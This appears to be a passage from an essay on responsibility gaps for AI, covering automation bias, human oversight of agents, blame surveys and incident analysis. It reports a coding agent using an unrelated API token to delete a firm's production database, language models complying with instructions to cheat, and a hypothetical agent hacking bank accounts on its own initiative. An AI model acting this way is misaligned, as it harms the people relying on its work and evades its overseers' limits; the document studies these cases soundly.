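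The supervisor may have had a point. A full container lasts about four hours on average, so an alert after half an hour is much more suspicious than a typical one. The calculation also includes only two options for the operator, to flush the container or to inspect it for fifteen minutes. A phone call would have taken almost no time. Whether he should have made it depends on how busy he was and whether he had any reason to doubt this particular alert, but neither affects his score of 0.

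Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for assigning responsibility for a single mistake. In their example, an AI system makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If the system keeps a case and gets it wrong, and a person would have got it right, they hold the system and the designer of the rule for passing cases on responsible. If the system passes on a case that it would have got wrong, and the person gets it wrong too, they hold the person responsible. This second verdict is hard to reconcile with the control condition, since they describe such mistakes as beyond the abilities of both human and machine. But the method includes the designer, who has no separate score in the dairy or the weapon example.

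The ResQu formula leaves such people out because it takes the machine's variables as given, so it counts any influence that people have through the machine as the machine's own. An employer who sets the pass mark for hiring software may decide thousands of rejections that way. If nobody reviews them, the software's output determines every one, and the human score is 0. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) uses a related ratio that does count this influence, dividing the information that a person's input provides about the output by the total information in the output. By that measure, someone who gives a writing program detailed instructions can contribute a great deal without editing any of the result. The measure suits people who instruct a machine and then leave it to work, but it does not show whether they could have stopped it once it had started.

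## How human overseers perform and whom people blame

Whether it is fair to blame an overseer for missing a machine's mistake depends partly on how often people in her position catch such mistakes. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many the checkers miss.

### Doctors and planted errors

People sometimes accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency that researchers first described in aviation and call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate for medicine from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced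 radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many errors get through in practice. But it suggests that experience only partly protects people from automation bias.

Experiments with real language models have found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. Because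 only half of their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the difference between the averages.

All 44 participants in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this provision. The trial suggests that awareness is not enough. A warning at the moment of decision may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians did a similar task with ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. Three other language models determined the colour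 of the light.

Checking an AI system's sources can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

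The physicians rated the sources themselves, so those the system had already persuaded may have given them higher ratings. But if the sources did mislead the physicians, they went wrong while doing what a careful overseer is supposed to do. Under the knowledge condition, that is a much better excuse than not having looked at the sources.

Other medical studies are more reassuring. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's opinion in only 0.6% of observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who did and did not have a chatbot's help with real patients, and found no sign that those with help simply adopted what the chatbot had written. Figures like the 0.6% should matter to a hospital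 deciding whether to buy such a system. But that figure is low partly because the AI is usually right, and it does not measure how often pathologists catch the AI's errors, which is what matters for judging a pathologist who missed one.

Discrimination is hard for a human overseer to spot, because someone who reads one application at a time cannot tell that the software rejects women more often than men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. That much independence would probably earn a high ResQu score, but it did not filter out the biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.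 The fair AI did reduce gender bias, so choosing better software helped where adding a person had not. The employer or bank makes that choice, and can also look for patterns across all its decisions.

### People supervising AI agents

Overseeing an AI agent involves checking more than a single recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, and they decided for themselves when the work was finished. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

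Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defective tasks they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Skill helped. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Seeing the agent fail openly seemed to make people more careful, but very briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

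These programmers had permission to change the code, the tools to test it and, unlike the bank supervisor with two seconds to release a payment, some control over how long they took. They therefore had most of what override ability requires, but they lacked a reason to suspect this piece of code. Anyone who hands in work after a few minutes, knowing that the checks are incomplete, takes a risk and can be criticised for it. Still, when people miss three defects in five, it is hard to treat one person's miss as a serious failing. A firm is more to blame if it knows these figures and still relies on one reviewer as its only safeguard.

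Better displays have not solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. On one task in the first study, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable.

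Outside the laboratory, agents also interrupt people with requests for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, so it is uncertain how common this fatigue is at work. Professional developers know their own code better than study participants know the exercises they are given, which could help them notice errors, but deadlines could make them check less carefully.

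### Accepting responsibility without paying attention

Of all human overseers, drivers of partly automated cars are the ones researchers have questioned most closely about responsibility. Tesla's software can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with Tesla users from an earlier project published in 2023. They wanted to know whether the drivers understood the system and accepted responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires.

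The drivers knew the rules but often did not follow them. Thirty-nine mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one. One driver rested their hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car displayed a reminder. Nineteen said they kept control and responsibility, and one of them expected that blaming the software in court would fail. These numbers count the people who brought up a subject, so they are not rates. The researchers also recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts. The study treats the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's instructions do, although philosophers dispute whether Tesla can fairly assign responsibility this way.

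Many drivers said they were more alert with Full Self-Driving Beta, then experimental, than with the older Autopilot, which they trusted more. TechSpot reports that Tesla's current version still makes the driver responsible at all times. If trust reduces attention, each improvement in the software will make drivers less reliable as backups, while Tesla will ask just as much of them. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Maintaining that perception would conflict with the purpose of a product that people buy to make driving less stressful.

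*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, supports the same conclusion. The more people trusted a self-driving car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over. They said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Champagne and Tonkens expected that signing to accept responsibility for a robot army would make a general more careful. The results from both groups of drivers give that idea little support, though probably few of the drivers were thinking about the possibility of prison.

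### Rules, examples and goals

People who delegate a task decide how precisely to say what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this choice affects their honesty. In the first study, 597 people in the United States each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported, up to 60 cents. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

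| Who reported the rolls | What the participant chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report after each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | What it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

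The second study had 801 participants, and those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by what the participants had to spell out. Someone who cheats by setting rules must write "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is obviously a lie, whereas someone who cheats by setting goals only has to turn a dial towards profit and let the program produce the false reports. Setting goals gives participants some deniability but little excuse, because most people in a separate group who saw the training data correctly predicted how a program trained on each set would behave. The participants probably knew what they were asking for, so they met the knowledge condition as well as the control condition.

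The study's design may partly explain the size of the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the observed 15%. The pattern also appeared when the dial had different labels and when the outcome was how high the reported rolls were. Neither check fully rules out random setting, because that would also raise the reported rolls.

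In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the machine. People and machines differed much more in how they carried out the instructions. Many of the 975 people paid to follow them refused to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. A fourth study used a tax game in which under-reporting took money from the Red Cross. Across both games, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while the models complied with about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions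 reduced the models' compliance most.

These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the comparison is relevant to Porter and colleagues' point that a human delegate can take blame that the delegator does not deserve. An employee can also refuse a dishonest instruction, which protects the victim and leaves the employer responsible only for the attempt. If a machine does whatever it is told, the person instructing it has more control over the result and a weaker claim that someone else is to blame.

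### The safety driver in Tempe

One night in March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes and alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react.

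The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for designing software that did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, disabling the carmaker's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control, and doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

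Uber quickly settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and in 2020 the company sold its self-driving division. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of people like Vasquez a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older cases, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

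Vasquez only partly fits the description. She had more control than an operator whose first warning comes 0.2 seconds before impact, because she could have watched the road, and she is to blame for looking at her phone instead. But Uber gave her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention, and switched off a device that might have compensated for this. Her conviction may well have been fair, but it is harder to accept that she was the only one held criminally responsible.

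### Whom people blame in surveys

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) presented participants with crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less. When an overseer misses a machine's mistake, both have nearly always made an error, so this finding gives some experimental support to Elish's idea. However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

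People are willing to blame machines. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants blamed the system if they thought it knew about the risk, and the more sophisticated it was, the more blame they seemed to shift to it from its user. A manufacturer could exploit this by making its product sound more sophisticated than it is.

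Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) studied bail decisions in two experiments with 200 people each. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same decision, but assigned the human more responsibility for present and future duties. They expected both to justify their decisions, which suggests that the public wants answerability from machines as well as people, whether or not machines can provide it. When Lima's group later asked who should pay for harm that machines cause, respondents named both users and developers, but expected developers to pay more.

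Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Kneer and Christen relate this to Danaher's "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves to be punished.

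Surveys like this one are good evidence about the intuitions on which Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap relies. But they cannot show that the soldiers' relatives would be right to blame the aircraft, just as a poll cannot show that a defendant is guilty. Strawson's followers will give the results more weight because they hold that practices of blaming determine who is responsible. Even they need not accept every judgment people make after reading a short story online, especially if participants in one experiment blame the machine and participants in another excuse it.

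### An AI agent that robs banks

More recent work describes agents much like those now in use. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had asked for.

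| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money, with no method given | 50 | 74 |
| Nothing of the kind (the AI chose both the goal and the method) | 49 | 73 |

When the user ordered the crime, the user and the AI both did something wrong, and participants blamed the human more, much as Awad's participants did. The other two rows are more puzzling, because participants blamed a user who had asked for money no more than one whose AI had started seeking power on its own, yet they blamed both users considerably. They may have thought that anyone who uses such an agent takes a risk and should answer for it, or they may just have wanted a human to blame. The ratings fit either explanation, but only the first would justify the blame.

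In the dice experiments, people cheated most when they could give a machine a goal and leave the method open. Someone who suspects that an agent will break the law to reach a goal has a reason to keep her instructions vague, because the drop from 87 to 50 suggests that observers may blame her less if it does. The user in the story had no such suspicion, though, and participants might have been harsher on one who had.

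In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story also included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause, and the user's rating fell but the AI's did not. The user's part in an accident is therefore likely to look bigger in a news report that doesn't mention the system's developer.

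## Whether an unfilled gap would be bad

Da Silva treats the moral status of responsibility gaps as a separate question from whether they exist. Suppose a self-driving car kills a cyclist although everyone who built, tested and approved it took due care, so nobody is to blame. Philosophers who think such gaps are bad say that the family will want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it, that manufacturers will grow careless, that nobody will pay or apologise, and that nobody will learn from the death. Some of these problems follow from having nobody to blame, but others can be remedied without blaming anyone.

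### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues roughly as follows.

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either the agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the companies and programmers behind them.
4. Often none of these will deserve it.
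5. So there will be a growing gap between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves.

To support the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people will punish wrongdoers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they base the punishment more on the offender's guilt than on deterrence. For the fourth step, he assumes that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. This makes the retribution gap wider than a gap in blame, since an engineer who forgot a routine check may deserve her colleagues' resentment but not prison.

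Someone who believes in deserved punishment can reply that nothing has gone wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but worries that frustrated people may punish a scapegoat. His example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A rule that made executives answer for robots as commanders answer for troops could be just as unfair. Manufacturers could also divert anger from themselves by making robots look more human, since people seem more inclined to blame humanoid robots. And if courts keep finding nobody to punish, people may lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. But Danaher also sees an opportunity for reformers who think punishment should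 aim to reduce harm, because the public may be more willing to listen to them.

Fining a company might not satisfy people either. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, finds it odd to want more blameworthiness in the world just so that people can have someone to blame. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the frustrated wish to blame is itself the harm, but a weaker one to Danaher, who worries that an angry crowd will turn on an innocent executive. A court can protect the executive by acquitting her and explaining why, even if no one else is guilty. The family will still want a culprit, even if they receive an insurance payment or an apology.

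### Whether people would grow careless

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that designers and operators who can legitimately avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people cannot legitimately avoid blame. In his example, an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. A gap can therefore arise only where people took due care and meant no harm, and in those cases there is no wrongdoing for blame to deter. Königs also challenges those who believe in gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm but is blameless when an autonomous machine causes it.

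This is probably Königs's best argument, but it assumes that others can recognise carelessness. He admits that it is hard to say how much care people should take when a technology is new and unpredictable, so some will get more blame than they deserve and others less. Suppose a manufacturer can skip a test that costs €3 million, and that skipping it will cause accidents for which a careless firm would owe €4 million. If the victims have only a 50% chance of proving carelessness, the firm expects to pay €2 million, so it saves €1 million by skipping the test. The firm is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap, but its incentive to be careful is too weak. Making it pay for every accident, whether or not anyone can prove fault, would restore the incentive without blaming anybody.

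Königs also assumes that responsibility disappears completely in a gap. But an engineer whose small lapse kills six people is partly to blame, and Königs's argument does not settle whether a small amount of blame deters such lapses.

### Payment, respect and learning

The loss of compensation is the easiest to prevent. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* points out that a driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. An insurer can still pay the person she hits. Danaher thinks strict liability or a public insurance fund could also compensate the victims of robots. The choice between them affects deterrence, because if taxpayers finance the fund, the manufacturer in the last example has no financial reason to run the test.

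Sparrow claims that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and this objection is harder to answer with money. Königs replies that showing respect matters much less than saving even one life, and that if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians, using them may be the best way to respect civilians. He says an army can also honour the dead with monuments or a minute's silence, and that people can change what counts as disrespect because it is partly a convention. He thinks these replies also apply to self-driving cars and factory robots.

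The point about saving lives is strong. The monuments are less convincing because they aren't addressed to anyone in particular, and the cyclist's family may want to ask someone who worked on the car what happened. Kiener's paralysed patient wanted the same thing. That person has to be answerable, but on Kiener's view she can be answerable without being to blame. A sincere apology from her could show respect in a way that an insurer's cheque does not.

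Learning from a failure doesn't require someone to blame either. Investigators can examine the car's records and test its software, and engineers may speak more freely if they don't expect punishment. But someone must be assigned to act on the findings so that other cars don't fail in the same way.

### Choices that nobody can get right

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person can meet one moral obligation only by leaving another unmet. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma, either because nobody can have an obligation to do the impossible or because the doctor should save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life.

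Danaher follows Bernard Williams, who likened moral conflicts to conflicts of desire more than to conflicts of belief. A man who believes that he married on a Friday gives up that belief when he learns that it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. The doctor's obligation to the patient who died similarly persists, and she may feel guilty however well she chose.

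People facing a tragic choice can deny that there is a conflict, make the choice and live with it, or get somebody else to make it. Delegating usually moves the burden to another person. Social media companies, for instance, employ moderators to look at traumatising posts so that users don't have to. Danaher argues that a machine could make the choice without suffering, but that this relieves people only if nobody then traces responsibility back to them. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable.

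The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating is a different decision. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field have not chosen where the boundary goes. He also says that people arguably should not be held responsible for the outcomes of tragic choices, and hopes that machines will help end this practice. But if a doctor never deserved blame for such a choice, handing it to a machine removes only guilt and unfair criticism. That is a benefit, but it does not depend on there being a responsibility gap.

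Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend gaps even where no choice is tragic. In their example, a government can use either officials or an equally accurate AI to decide who qualifies for financial aid. Both will wrongly refuse some people. If officials decide, some of them will be responsible for wronging an applicant, which is bad for them even if nobody ever finds out. To support this, they imagine a parent whose daughter Anna has been in a fight with Dora, in which one girl attacked and the other defended herself. The parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody would ever know.

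They conclude only that the government has one reason to prefer the AI, which other reasons may outweigh. Their argument also depends on the assumption that the AI and the official are equally accurate. An official who dreads wronging someone may read the file twice, which protects applicants.

### One ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Software scores each patient's chance of survival and expected years of life, and the ventilator goes to the patient with the higher score. The doctor can truthfully say that she did not choose, but whoever decided how to weigh chance of survival against years of life made the tragic choice in advance, for patients they will probably never meet.

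Defenders of algorithms often praise software for forcing people to state such trade-offs. Danaher answers that designers can leave them opaque if stating them would bring the burden back. In the ventilator case, relieving the doctor of that burden does not seem to justify the opacity. The dead patient's family could not find out why she was denied the ventilator, and it would be harder for anyone to notice that the software gave disabled patients unfairly low scores. A published rule or a lottery would also spare the doctor from choosing, and everyone could see how it worked. Danaher accepts lotteries for some finely balanced cases, but thinks that choices with many considerations, such as how to fund different hospitals, need a system that weighs them.

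Relieving the doctor of the choice may also make her less careful, which could harm patients. If she has to choose who dies, she has a strong motive to avoid the choice by phoning other hospitals or checking whether one patient could manage without the machine. If the software chooses, she may just read the result. Her character may suffer too. Danaher concedes that people who delegate too readily may lose the ability to make moral decisions, and says that societies must find the right balance.

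The managers may benefit even more than the doctor. Perhaps there is only one ventilator because they decided not to buy a second, and that decision may have been careless rather than tragic. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their own moral responsibility by having a technology act and letting it keep others from demanding an account. Danaher's safeguard, asking openly before delegating whether the choice is really tragic, is sensible, but it requires someone to be responsible for asking.

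*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends nearly the opposite, that clinicians and institutions share responsibility for opaque systems. Using such a system leaves them understanding less about the basis of a diagnosis, and refusing it leaves them with the errors and biases of human doctors, so the paper concludes that they will be culpably ignorant of something either way. "Culpably" seems too strong, since ignorance that nobody could avoid is normally an excuse, but clinicians and institutions can still accept a duty to answer to patients.

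### Someone the victim can affect

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue that the debate has focused too much on knowledge and control. People often don't know why they acted as they did, and we hold them responsible anyway. Automated systems often lack a person who is vulnerable to the reactions of those harmed.

Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first case, a doctor made the mistake and cannot say why. She and the patient both know that she has to answer for it, and his pain may lead her to consult colleagues more often. In the second, the patient uploaded his test results to an AI system. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output as part of a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met him, and it is unclear which of them should face him. If a single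 doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, she might understand the error no better, but she would obviously be the one to answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant therefore attribute the gap mainly to how organisations divide up work.

A hospital would need someone who both meets injured patients and has the authority to get the system changed or withdrawn. In another of their examples, an airline strands a passenger, and the desk agent can only read out an automated system's decision. She did not cause the problem and cannot fix it, so the passenger's anger hurts her without improving anything. Vallor and Vierkant leave the solution to later work, though they doubt that a well-meaning organisation's apology will be enough if its staff can do nothing more.

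One might reply that an engineer can learn from an incident report without meeting anybody, and that a regulator who can order changes will improve safety more than one patient's grief will. Vallor and Vierkant would answer that, besides improving safety, being able to confront those who harm us and having to face those we harm builds trust and teaches us to see ourselves as responsible people. This answer is more persuasive for a doctor and her patient than for strangers in a road accident, who had no prior relationship.

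### Which losses belong to which gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, do not produce the same losses.

| Loss | Gap it mainly depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deserves the punishment people want | Culpability | Only a guilty person could deserve it. |
| Weaker deterrence | Active responsibility | Careless people remain blameworthy, but may not recognise their duties or care about them. |
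| No compensation | None of the four | A blameless firm or an insurer can pay. |
| Disrespect to victims | Moral accountability, or public accountability if an agency did the harm | Victims are owed an answer even when nobody is at fault. |
| Nobody learns | Both kinds of accountability, and active responsibility | Someone must explain the failure, and someone must act on the explanation. |
| Nobody whom victims can affect | Moral accountability and active responsibility | An explanation alone could come from a person who is indifferent to them. |

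This makes Danaher's welcome gaps look riskier. He says much of the relief comes from giving up forward-looking responsibility, the expectation that a person should take charge of the choice. That is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. The doctor with one ventilator does not need that much relief, because her hospital can tell her she is not to blame for the patient who died and still expect her to have phoned around for a second machine.

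## Who controls an AI agent acting for a firm

A firm that uses an AI agent has usually built very little of it. One company trains the model, another writes the program around it, and the firm connects the result to its own accounts and gives it to its staff. Each of the three controls something important, but if the agent harms someone, perhaps none of them had enough control to deserve much of the blame.

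### How control is divided

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles customer complaints. An employee asks it only to draft a reply. Her employer has connected it to customer records and outgoing email, and the company that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent discloses private information. Brinsa attributes the leak to the combination of instructions, permissions and product design, and distinguishes the control that the developer, the deployer and the user each have.

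The developer's part can be divided between two companies. The company that trains the model shapes its dispositions, such as how readily it checks with someone before taking drastic action. The company that builds an application on the model writes its standing instructions and decides which steps need confirmation. The deploying firm grants the agent credentials and sets its limits, and the employee assigns its task.

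| | Can foresee | Can forbid | Can watch | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Kinds of mistake that appear in testing | Types of use, through training and contract terms | Patterns across many customers, if it runs the model itself | A customer's access, but rarely one action |
| Application builder | How the model handles the tools it supplies | Particular commands, or commands without confirmation | Each step, if the program reports it | A step that is waiting for confirmation |
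| Deploying firm | What the agent could damage with its access | Access to any of its accounts or files | Its own systems and records | The agent, by cancelling its credentials |
| Employee | Whether this task is risky | Little, except by asking the agent not to do something | The screen, while she is looking at it | The current task, if she has time |

These powers are typical but vary with the product. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot monitor or stop the copies.

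"Forbidding" an agent to do something can also mean either instructing it not to or denying it the necessary access. An instruction not to delete anything works only if the model follows it, whereas an agent whose credentials do not permit deletion cannot delete anything. Brinsa observes that access usually determines how much damage is possible. The employee can mostly only instruct the agent, while her employer can restrict its access.

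### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Car-rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data those firms depended on, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token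 to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

The next morning was a Saturday, and people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

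Crane blamed both of his suppliers. Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. Railway's interface deleted live data without requiring confirmation, and its backups sat in the same volume as the data. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations, environments or resources.

Railway conceded a good deal. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explained that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions by a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay for programs. Abdelwahab disagreed with Crane about tokens. Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Crane's had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

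Both may be partly right. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but he does not mention a way to limit what it can do there. Managing a live service's web domains presumably requires access to the live environment, so a token limited to that environment might still have let the agent delete the database.

### Who could have prevented it

Whoever gave the agent its task had the right to stop it but no realistic chance to do so, because they had not asked for a deletion and nobody can interrupt a single command halfway through.

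PocketOS had more control, because it could have kept a recent backup with another company. It could also have stored the token where the agent would not find it, although it had less reason to do so while it believed the token was harmless. Not knowing that the backups could be lost is a weak excuse, since Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane was in a similar position to the man who started the treadmill without reading the sign, except that Crane's warning was in the manual and not above the button.

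Railway could have delayed deletions at any time, and did so within days once it had a reason. It also knew how its interface handled deletions. In the help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer, who had not used an AI agent, reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

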